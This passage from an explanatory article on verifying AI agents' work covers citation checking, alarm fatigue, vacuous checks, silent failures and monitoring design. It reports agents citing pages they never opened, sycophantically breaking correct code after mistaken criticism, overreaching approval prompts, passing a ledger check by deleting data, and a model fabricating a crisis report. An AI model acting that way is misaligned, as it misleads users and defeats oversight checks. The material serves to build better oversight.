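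Singha Roy and colleagues had two people score 73 conclusions for overstatement on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave the same score to 58% of the conclusions. The automated judge matched one of them on 56%, about as often as the other person did. When the judge flagged a conclusion as materially overstated, that same person agreed 62% of the time.

None of these people were chosen for their expertise in the reports' subject. Jeong has not yet compared the biomedical verdicts with those of medical experts either. The share of unsupported citations was 10.6% instead of 15.9% when a model from a different family judged them. A company that relies on such a checker for legal or medical claims should have its own expert grade a sample.

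Testing whether a link opens costs almost nothing, but judging whether a source supports a claim requires a model to read the source. In Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment, the documents cited in a report totaled an average of 117,000 tokens for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5, or roughly 15,000 per document (a token is a word or part of a word). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, checking one claim against one document costs about 1.5 cents. Their more thorough method compares every conclusion with every cited document twice, once for support and once for objections. At the same price, that reading alone costs between 23 and 65 cents per conclusion.

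At $30 an hour, a clerk who spends three minutes checking each claim costs $1.50 per claim. If 62% of the flags are right, the clerk reviews about 1.6 flagged claims for each real error, which costs about $2.40. An exact quotation match speeds up this review because the clerk can start at the right sentence in the source.

### Citations that pass and still mislead

If the supplier's annual report has a misprint, the briefing can quote it exactly and pass every check on the link. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that a single misleading document can lead a research agent to a false conclusion. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) instructs a judge to test the source itself by searching the web for the document's specific numbers, dates and named studies. The judge may not reject a claim just because it is unfamiliar.

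Such a search can find ten news sites that repeat the 12% figure from one mistaken press release. These pages share an origin, so they are not independent evidence. The checker should trace each page's references and count the origins instead of the pages. If a page names no origin, wording identical to another page's may mean that they share one.

A selective quotation also passes an exact-match check. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report that favoured one method of generating images over another, partly because people preferred pictures from a model called Emu3 to those from SDXL. The Emu3 paper contains that result, but it also has a table in which Emu3 scores lower than SDXL on an automatic test. A checker that looks only for support will stop at the preference result. The researchers therefore search the same documents again for anything that limits or contradicts the claim.

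An agent can also write a claim from memory and then look for a page that agrees with it. The link may pass all five questions and still misrepresent where the claim came from. This matters less if the page is reliable and fully supports the claim, but an agent that searches only for agreement is likely to miss contrary evidence. The harness can detect many of these cases by checking its log to see whether the agent opened the page before writing the sentence. Most citations by Luna and Sonnet 5 would fail this test because the agents never opened the pages.

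### The report about a Chinese ship

A reader may not know that a claim came from a model. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

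Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how CNN traced the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The system reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up the result in the usual format of an intelligence report, which apparently made it look like conventional work.

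Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and called the operation off.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

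A link to the manifest would have let a reader compare the listed cargo with the report's description. The link might not have been enough, because the chatbot had drawn on several sources and perhaps none of them stated its conclusion. The description also needed a label identifying it as a chatbot's inference and listing the records behind it. The second use of AI could easily have removed such a label while reformatting the text. The software that formats reports should therefore copy the labels itself and block any report that is missing one.

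## False alarms and alarm fatigue

A check makes an error visible only if somebody responds to the alarm. A false alarm flags a correct result, such as an invoice that fails the sum check because the formula leaves out a discount. A nuisance alarm is accurate but needs no action, such as a read-back that reports a payment as pending at noon when the bank completes it an hour later as usual. Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's responses as unhelpful alarms accumulate. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* quotes the international standard for medical alarms, which associates alarm fatigue with a "delayed, inadequate, inappropriate, or absent" response.

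People's trust in a check depends on its precision, the share of its alarms that are worth the interruption. They can't judge its detection rate because they don't see the errors it misses. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* cites psychology experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or respond to them more slowly. Precision falls as errors become rarer, so if a company installs a better agent but keeps its old checks, its clerks may trust those checks less.

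### Hospital monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in a hospital's five adult intensive-care units for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the stored heart traces and other measurements, and found that 88.8% were false. Even among the 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. The paper also describes a patient who died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

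These counts don't show how much the alarms slow people down. Becker's Hospital Review's news item *Study* summarises research that used 551 hours of video from a children's hospital. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, and nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond. But they took 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a potentially lethal rhythm, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift.

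*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and milder ones after 132 seconds. It took an extra 128 alarms per hour to add one second to the response to severe alarms, but fewer than five to add a second for milder ones. The data didn't show which alarms were false, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how strongly alarm load affects fatigue. Still, people seem to keep responding quickly to alarms they can recognise as serious, even when alarms are frequent.

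### Drug warnings that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these warnings. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the 62 primary-care prescribers who overrode warnings most often. About 68% were appropriate, and the others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

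A doctor can override a warning and still act on it, in which case the warning has worked. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that hospital doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 warnings. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%) as recommended.

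*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examines possible causes of fatigue using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Their likelihood of accepting one fell a further 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Responses to six new reminders didn't decline over time, which suggests that overload and repetition matter more than growing familiarity with a reminder. However, the paper cites another study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Both studies are observational, so other differences between clinicians or periods may explain part of the results.

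### Code warnings at Google and Facebook

Static analysis tools search code for likely bugs without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a week in 2009 when engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were unimportant. Google now counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the warning is correct.

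Developers may ignore even mostly accurate warnings if they arrive at the wrong time or reach the wrong person. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that the team behind a tool called Infer at first ran it every night and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to developers. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, yet developers fixed almost none of them. When Infer commented on new code during review instead, with the same analysis and false-alarm rate, developers fixed more than 70%. They explained that a warning about old code interrupted other work and often reached the wrong person.

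### People who approve agents' actions

Many agents ask their user for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent asks to do more than its task requires. Participants approved about half of the overreaching actions they were prompted about (371 of 745). The rate was 40% in the human-in-the-loop group and 67% among people who had written their own permission rules, but those rules changed which actions led to a prompt, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

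The experiment measures poor judgement of prompts, which may occur even without fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) links the problem more directly to repetition. Software practitioners in the study described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. Tool makers should therefore be cautious about treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so even an attentive user couldn't judge it.

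Developers also reject much of what AI reviewers flag. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. False positives accounted for 43.3% of the rejections, or about 24% of all reviews. Another 23.7% of the rejections concerned deliberate design choices. Some feedback is still useful. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) counted 114 discussions in which developers accepted an agent's comment and 63 in which they found it wrong.

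The older research carries over best where the task is similar, as with warnings about code. Approving an agent's action is in one respect harder than answering a hospital alarm. A nurse can look at the patient, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. An agent's approval prompts may also look alike, while hospital monitors use different sounds for severe and mild alarms. The older research's numbers therefore don't transfer, so a company should measure how its own reviewers respond.

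### How agents respond to true warnings

The agent itself is often the first to receive an alarm. It may ignore a true warning, as agents did when they reported counts that had failed a check. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested whether a more helpful warning changes this behavior.

The program learns rules from clean runs, for example that a price is always positive, that the flight number in a response matches the one requested, or that one figure can always be calculated from another by the same formula. It accepts a rule only if enough examples support it and none breaks it. From 400 clean workflows, it derived 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a model. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and attaches a warning with the broken rule and a list of other tools that could supply the information. The agent can use one of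 these tools or ignore the warning. For instance, if a temperature arrives as text instead of a number, the agent sees the name of a second weather service.

The main test used ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects faults into tool results. Four models attempted 80 difficult workflows with silent faults, once with warnings and once without. Panthi and Abdelfattah then tried other settings:

| Test | Completed without warnings | Completed with warnings |
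|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze with faults, four models | 35 of 320 (10.9%) | 90 of 320 (28.1%) |
| ToolMaze with faults, a fifth model | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Retail service, impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Retail service, totals that don't add up | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Tasks in personal apps | 25 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| ToolMaze without faults, two models | 74 of 114 | 74 of 114 |

Warnings helped most where a fault usually stopped the agent from finishing. Where most runs succeeded despite the fault, the warnings caused about as many failures as they prevented. Even in the main test, 230 of 320 runs still failed.

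To find out which part of the warning helped, the researchers attached a general caution to every tool result in another 57 workflows and ran two models. The agents completed 43 of 114 runs when the caution included the list of recovery tools, 30 when it didn't, and 29 with no warning. In a separate comparison, naming the broken rule did no better than the general caution (40 against 43 of 114), though a test of this size could easily miss a difference of less than 18 percentage points. The agents already had instructions to watch for faulty data, so they apparently needed to know what else they could try.

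The program flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of clean ones when tested on the benchmark's own faults. Somebody who had not seen the rules then wrote new faults based on Wu's production incidents. Detection fell to about 46%, and the warnings no longer changed how many tasks the agents completed. The program caught 83% of faults in structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text. This helps explain why the same kind of rules did badly on the wrong but ordinary-looking counts in Dip and colleagues' experiment.

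Even a low false-alarm rate per result can affect many runs. In the test without faults, 14 of 114 runs (12%) received at least one false warning. Adding the monitor changed five runs from success to failure and five from failure to success. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but they show that an unchanged average success rate can hide harm to individual runs. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculate, using the least favourable ends of their estimates, that the warnings are worthwhile only if at least about a third of tasks contain a fault. The warnings added $0.13 to the cost of 160 runs, while a second model that reviewed every tool call added $9.24 and helped less.

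### How agents "repair" correct work

A report of a bug that has already been fixed is a false alarm. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested five models on 200 such reports. The agents changed working code in 35% to 65% of cases, sometimes after realising that the bug was gone. Longer reasoning made no significant difference. Telling agents only to reproduce the bug first had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it reduced how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone from 60.5% of cases to 47.5%. When the instruction also allowed agents to make no change, that rate rose from 65% to 80.5% for Sonnet and from 60.5% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.

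This instruction also made agents more likely to ignore true alarms. On 150 tasks where an earlier repair was incomplete or wrong, Sonnet left the code alone 81% of the time, up from 71%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 94% of the time, up from 77%. Needless editing seems specific to mistaken reports. On ordinary tasks, *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that about 11% of agents' code changes were unneeded, slightly less than in developers' own work.

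Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, studied what happens when a user wrongly criticises finished work. In one example, an agent's code passes all 153 tests. The user says it is wrong without giving a failing case, and the agent rewrites it and breaks three tests. Bui's remedy is a private list that the agent writes before it reads the criticism, with its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence. If the evidence is strong and the complaint is vague, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, it investigates. The table gives the percentage of correct work that five Gemini models spoiled after mistaken criticism, without and with the list, rounded to whole numbers:

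| Work | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash | 3.6 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4.0 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 28 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 13 → 0 | 13 → 0 | 9 → 0 |
| Professional reports | 93 → 7 | 100 → 33 | 53 → 13 | 27 → 0 | 0 → 7 |
| Exam answers | 70 → 15 | 66 → 23 | 35 → 13 | 20 → 6 | 8 → 6 |

The newest model gave in least often, which agrees with the finding in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) that stronger models abandon correct answers less readily. The report tests covered only 20 scenarios, so those percentages are imprecise. Writing the list after reading the criticism helped very little, and telling the agent to be stubborn made it reject valid hints too. A harness could apply the same idea by storing the checks a result has passed and showing them to the agent with any new alarm.

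Mistaken criticism is common when one model reviews another. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed matched pairs of correct and wrong programs. GPT-6 Astra and the two other strict reviewers rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs, while the lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of 143 correct ones. The agent could run code, but in 168 of the 171 runs in which it used commands, it ran only its own replacement for the program. An agent that follows such a reviewer's advice may break correct work, so the harness should require a failing case before allowing a repair.

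### Designing alarms that people and agents can use

The evidence supports blocking on exact checks and only warning on learned ones. Google similarly lets a check stop a program from compiling only if it produces no effective false positives, but allows up to 10% for checks that comment during code review. Its engineers made the compile-time checks produce errors because developers ignored compiler warnings. If Outcome Monitors had blocked instead of warning, its false alarms would have interrupted 12% of the fault-free runs. For learned checks that give a score, *E-valuator* (2025) describes a statistical method for keeping the false-alarm rate below a chosen limit.

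A block that people can lift still works partly as a warning. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password before prescribing a flagged combination. They still overrode 65.3% of the warnings, though the conversation ensured that they knew the risk. The response to an alarm also needs separate testing. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, starting a scripted recovery instead of stopping and resetting the robot cut the excess cost of the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than never intervening in the two main tests.

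An alarm should name the failed property and suggest a next step. For agents, only suggesting a next step has clear support, from the test that removed the list of recovery tools. For people, the wording matters too. About once a week, a Google developer reported that a correct warning about a text-formatting function was wrong. The team changed the message to state that the function accepts only one kind of placeholder, and the complaints stopped. In the invoice run, "Validation failed" is much less useful than "Invoice 64: net plus tax exceeds the total by €90; compare the discount line in the PDF."

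Ancker and colleagues' findings imply that repeated alarms should be merged, although they did not test this. Doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also wanted a single message when all of a patient's blood tests were back. If the bank's server fails during the invoice run, the clerk should get one alarm that lists all 83 unconfirmed payments. The harness should merge only alarms with the same cause, because the clerk could otherwise miss a rejected account number among the timeouts.

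A review budget limits how many alarms a person handles. At ten minutes per alarm, a clerk with two hours a day can review 12. If a batch produces 27 alarms, the harness should rank them by expected loss, which is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. A 5% chance of losing €20,000 (an expected loss of €1,000) comes before a 30% chance of losing €200 (€60). The 15 results the clerk doesn't reach count as unknown, and their payments stay on hold. A text classifier can still be useful for this ranking even if half its flags are wrong.

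Support for budgets comes mostly from models and industry experience. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending more actions for review can make the system less safe. The model uses real scored data, but no human reviewers took part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft recommends sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions.

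Google also has a process for retiring unhelpful checks. Developers can mark a warning "Please fix" or "Not useful". If the ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks for a tool exceeds 10%, the team disables the tool until its author improves it. Before removing a check, a company should find out why people don't act on it. Infer needed better timing, and the formatting check needed a clearer message. A drug warning may look useless if the software records every override as a rejection, even when the doctor adjusts the dose.

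### Whether fewer alarms bring back silence

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* acknowledges that a tool will miss real bugs if it suppresses uncertain alarms. Facebook's engineers accept more false alarms for security and privacy problems than for minor issues, because missing a security or privacy problem can do more harm.

An error stays silent if nobody acts on the alarm. Suppose a check raises 27 alarms, 8 of them true, and the clerk properly investigates half of the 27. On average, the clerk finds 4 errors. A stricter threshold might raise only 10 alarms, 6 of them true. If the clerk then investigates 90% of the alarms, the average rises to 5.4. The stricter threshold is better only if the clerk was investigating fewer than about two-thirds of the original alarms, so the company has to measure that share before changing the threshold.

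The company can also suppress alarms without deleting them. The harness can record every suppressed alarm, include the total in the daily summary, and give the clerk a small random sample to investigate each week. If the sample contains more real errors than expected, the company should lower the threshold again.

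## Checks that silently stop working

When a check raises fewer alarms, the agent may have improved, or the check may have stopped testing anything. A check that passes because it tests nothing is called vacuous. Its code may never run, or it may run on an empty list or search for something that can't occur.

### Why a vacuous check looks healthy

Many checks count violations and pass when the count is zero, but the count is also zero when there is nothing to check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to repair a ledger that doesn't balance. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced that rule.

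Another of their checks was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It took the abbreviations of known law reports from a reference file, searched the document for citations that used them, and compared each one with the file. The file didn't include "F.3d", so the search never found the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100", and the check passed it. The researchers found 47 vacuous checks in 57 tasks from their own published catalogue, and all 47 had passed review. The fault is hard to see in the code because each condition is correct on its own.

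Benchmarks have the same problem. In some airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, the agent should refuse a refund and leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. Hardware engineers found vacuous checks much earlier. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites IBM's experience that about 20% of the formulas in a first verification run were trivially true, and that these always pointed to a real problem.

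A company can tell that a check has become suspiciously quiet only if it knows how often the check normally flags something. Suppose the sum check usually flags one invoice in 100. A working check would flag nothing in about 13% of batches of 200 invoices, so one quiet batch means little. Two quiet batches in a row would happen only about 2% of the time, so the company should test the check, although the agent may just have improved.

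### Twenty-two incidents in eight weeks

Wu's record of a personal-assistant system shows how many silent errors can get past a large set of checks. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which test whether its code and configuration follow the operators' rules. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents reached the live system, stayed silent for a time while the automated indicators showed no fault, and ended with a full written analysis. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice:

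| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped at an invalid character, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | Twelve tests passed on a heading format that the live system never produces |
| A program drops an error or its cause | 5 | An exhausted free quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
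| The system turns an error into plausible content | 4 | A model reported a "platform crisis" that had not happened |
| Somebody omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is blocked | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The "platform crisis" began with one malformed character in text from the web. Every night, a job sent about 290 notes to a language model in batches, then asked the model to find themes across the results. The character interrupted the program while it was writing a request, so the model's server received only half of it and returned error 400. The program's logging function printed the error on the channel meant for results, and the next program saved it as a finding. When the model received these error messages, it wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The system sent this analysis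 to the user as a routine digest. The most important fix was to send log messages to the separate error channel.

The 67 empty checks are a case of dropped errors. The program that ran the governance checks read each check's code from a named field in a configuration file. In 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty string instead. Python runs an empty string without an error, and the program recorded a pass. The operators discovered this only after months, when they deliberately violated a new rule and its check did not fire.

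The longest silent failure lasted 60 days and involved backups to an external disk. The operators tested and rejected six explanations while the Mac's security system was also blocking their diagnostic tools. The blocked tools returned empty output, which the operators' software recorded as normal. The tools now record "access denied" as a separate result. The shortest silent failure lasted 13 hours. The agent had saved notes in a file whose name had a special meaning to the system, which caused the system to delete every reply before it reached the user.

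A person reading the system's output noticed about 70% of the failures, for example because a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. Wu also examined 15 of the incidents in more detail. The governance checks that existed beforehand would have fully caught none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought of checking that aspect of the system. Checks added afterwards would block 13 of the 15 from recurring, including any they cover only in part. Wu concludes that such audits prevent old errors from returning but don't predict new ones.

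Fixing an error in one place was often not enough. The operators added a missing line of code to one script, but two days later the same line was missing from eight others after an automated tool edited them. Wu reports no recurrence of any error after the operators wrote a scan that checked the entire codebase for it.

The study covers only one system and only failures that somebody discovered. The system's two operators, Wu and the AI model Claude, classified the incidents without independent annotators. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper, though readers can check the numbers against a public repository. The 70% may reflect an unusually attentive user. The tests' share is almost zero partly because an error that a test caught never became a silent incident, so the study didn't count it.

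A study of silent incidents cannot show what share of all incidents are silent. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) puts that share at 53%, based on 36 publicly documented cases, but the cases were loosely selected. It even describes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, in use since 1999, as an AI system.

### A program that reads the output

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to automate part of what the human reader did. Every day, fixed rules search the system's output for signs of earlier failures, such as error codes in a digest. If a rule fires, a language model examines the text and must quote its evidence word for word. In a test, the rules caught all six known cases and flagged none of four sound texts, but they missed all four new kinds of fabrication. Sixteen of 24 incidents had left no text for such a program to read.

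The program raised no alarms in the first 12 days after its alarms went live. Wu had decided in advance not to count a quiet period as success, so Wu reports the program's precision as undefined. The program also had ten silent failures of its own. On the day the operators switched on its alarms, its reports stated that its findings affected the quality scores, but the harness added the findings only after preparing the request for the scores.

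From August to September 2026, Wu audited the system's other checks by asking what each would report if the thing it verified had failed. A check on the audit log returned "ok" when the log was missing. A scan for leaked passwords reported no leaks when it couldn't run. An alarm for a complete loss of the language model searched for a message that the monitored program never wrote. The alarm's unit test passed because it supplied the message itself.

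### Breaking the system on purpose

The most direct way to test a check is to cause the violation it should catch, confirm that the check fires, and undo the change. Wu's operators do this for every new check. This test takes less work than seeding enough faults to estimate a detection rate, because a single violation shows whether the check works at all.

For the invoice run, a programmer can prepare a copy of the ledger with one missing entry, one duplicate, one wrong amount and one draft. Before each monthly batch, the harness runs its checks on the copy, and each of the four errors must trigger an alarm that reaches the clerk. If preparing the copy takes two hours at $80 an hour, the one-time cost is $160, and each later run takes a few minutes at most.

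A simulated failure has to resemble the real one. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested an installation program with a stand-in that accepted every installation. Many real computers refused the installation, so the program failed for users even though the test had passed.

A check that passes when something does not happen needs a positive control, which is a similar action that must succeed. For example, a test that an agent can't read files outside its folder also passes if the agent can't read any files at all. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark for agent harnesses, pairs tests of this kind with a control, such as reading a permitted file. If the control fails, the benchmark counts the test as failed too.

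Checks written by a model need the same treatment. *Screen2Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 build computer tasks and their checks, then tested the checks on both correct and wrong executions. With a baseline method, 32 of 46 tasks had checks that accepted a wrong execution, such as an unfinished job or a wrong value in a form. With the paper's own method, only 3 of 40 tasks had any fault.

A program can find some vacuous tests without running them. *ProgramBench* (2026) lists suspicious patterns in test code, including tests with no assertion, tests that ignore their own errors, and tests that write the file they then compare with the result. A test is also suspicious if all its assertions are inside a loop over a list that may be empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 vacuous tests in their own project. Their first scanner missed a common variant, in which the test collects faulty items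 and then asserts that the collection is empty.

A check that has fired once may still miss many errors. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks rejected all 209 deliberately damaged results. But when the researchers damaged results in new ways, the same checks accepted 23.3% of those results. A ledger check can also require that all the original transactions are still there, but this doesn't work for a search for duplicate invoices, which should usually find nothing.

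### Counting the checks that ran

In a second production case, a system that could report only "passed" or "failed" reported "passed" even though some of its checks had not finished. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes this system, a release gate, which is a set of checks that new software must pass before a company can use it. The software searched stored sensor data for certain conditions. One of the software's databases had not been set up in the test environment, so any check that needed it stopped with an error. The gate completed neither of its two checks for false positives and only six of its eight checks for consistency. It counted violations only among the completed checks, found none, and passed the software in 48 seconds. The problem continued for about two weeks.

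Jeon added a third result, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The gate now also compares the number of checks that ran with the number in the list of checks, so the expected number stays correct when somebody adds one. The next release failed because only six of the eight consistency checks had run. It passed after the team repaired the environment and all eight ran.

The invoice agent's summary should therefore report "bank read-back: 200 expected, 0 run" rather than "0 payment errors". Blocking a release or holding a payment has drawbacks, so the company may prefer a milder response where a check is often unavailable for good reason. Jeon applies the strict rule to releases but not to programmers' offline tests.

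Counting doesn't reveal a check that runs but barely works. One of Jeon's detectors fired by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and the repaired gate would have passed the software even if that detector had not fired. Jeon's study is also hard to verify, because the company is anonymous and readers can't inspect its system. But Jeon does report unflattering evidence, including that a program Jeon wrote to keep confidential names out of the paper's files reported success when it had scanned no files.

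### Alarms that outlast the failure

An alarm is useless if the fault that triggers it also prevents its delivery. In one of Wu's incidents, the gateway that carried messages to the user was down for nine hours. A quiet-hours filter suppressed the alarms on both channels, including the emergency channel. Another program only logged a warning, and a restart script reported success without testing the gateway. The operators now send alarms about the gateway by a route that doesn't depend on it.

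Large companies have made the same mistake. Airbnb's *Monitoring reliably at scale* explains that the company's system for collecting performance data ran on the same infrastructure it monitored. After an outage in June 2025, Google promised to keep its monitoring and customer messages working even when Google Cloud is down, according to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*. A small company can send alarms by text message through a different provider than its email provider.

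A job that never starts can't raise an alarm, so it needs a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence triggers the alarm. GitLab's *Periodic Job Monitoring* describes an outside service that gives each job its own web address and expected interval. The job contacts the address on every run, and the service alerts GitLab if the job doesn't make contact in time.

The same method can test the alarm system itself. Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* alert fires all the time, and an outside service notifies somebody if it stops. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* describes a similar alert that goes to an empty destination to avoid noise, so nobody will notice when it stops unless another service monitors it.

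A heartbeat alarm may not cover a job that has never run. Splunk's *Heartbeat Check* warns that its alarm works only for computers that have reported at least once. So the company running the jobs also needs a list of the jobs that should run and a program that compares this list with the actual schedule and the day's completed runs. Wu's operators built such a program and at first also let it correct the schedule. It caused three incidents, so its audits now only report differences.

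A job can also run on time without doing its work. Wu found two jobs that had saved 327 notes over about five months. Each note contained only a command option, but the jobs reported every one as recorded. The invoice run should therefore send its heartbeat at the end and include in it the number of invoices posted, paid and checked.

### Reading a sample of what passed

Wu's operator spends 30 minutes a week reading the system's output as an ordinary user would, with no programming allowed. In the original study, this reading continued to find more silent failures than the automated checks did. At $30 an hour, it would cost a company $15 a week.

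For the invoice run, a random audit of passed results can also expose a broken check, but slowly. If 2% of the passed invoices are wrong and the clerk audits ten a month, it takes a year to reach a 91% chance of finding at least one, whereas a deliberate violation exposes a broken check the same day. However, audits can also reveal errors for which nobody has written a check.

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to divide this work between people and programs. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a 2026 report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues draw on three workshops and 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories, from whether a system still works as intended to its effects on society. They found no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools, and they list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as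 an open question. Workshop participants were also unsure what to do after a monitor detects an anomaly.

Wu's operators turn errors the reader finds into new checks. In August 2026, the operator noticed that a nightly digest had invented a credibility label and rated a social-media post as an industry source. Later that day, the system had a rule that compares every label with the permitted list. The rule flagged exactly those two errors when run on the original digest.

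## Where to place checks in a long workflow

The later a check finds an error, the more work the error has usually spoiled. Suppose the agent confuses suppliers 4417 and 4471 at the start of the invoice run. If a check catches this at once, the agent repeats one lookup. If the check comes after twelve postings, somebody has to reverse twelve ledger entries, and if it comes after the payments, the company has to ask the wrong supplier for its money back.

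*LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 failed agent runs in which people marked the earliest decisive error. That error came a median of 48 steps before the end of the run, and the best automatic method in the paper identified the exact step in only 24% of runs. When *TrajAudit* (2026), a diagnosis tool for coding agents, picked the wrong step, it picked one after the actual error 81% of the time. Restarting a run from such a step keeps the original error.

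Some actions are also harder to undo than others. The agent can delete a draft entry, but a posted entry needs a correcting entry, and money sent to a fraudster may be gone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a better model or prompt can't make an action easier to undo. Only different tools or a workflow that leaves irreversible steps until last can help. The invoice agent should therefore finish all its postings, and the harness should check them, before the first payment goes out.

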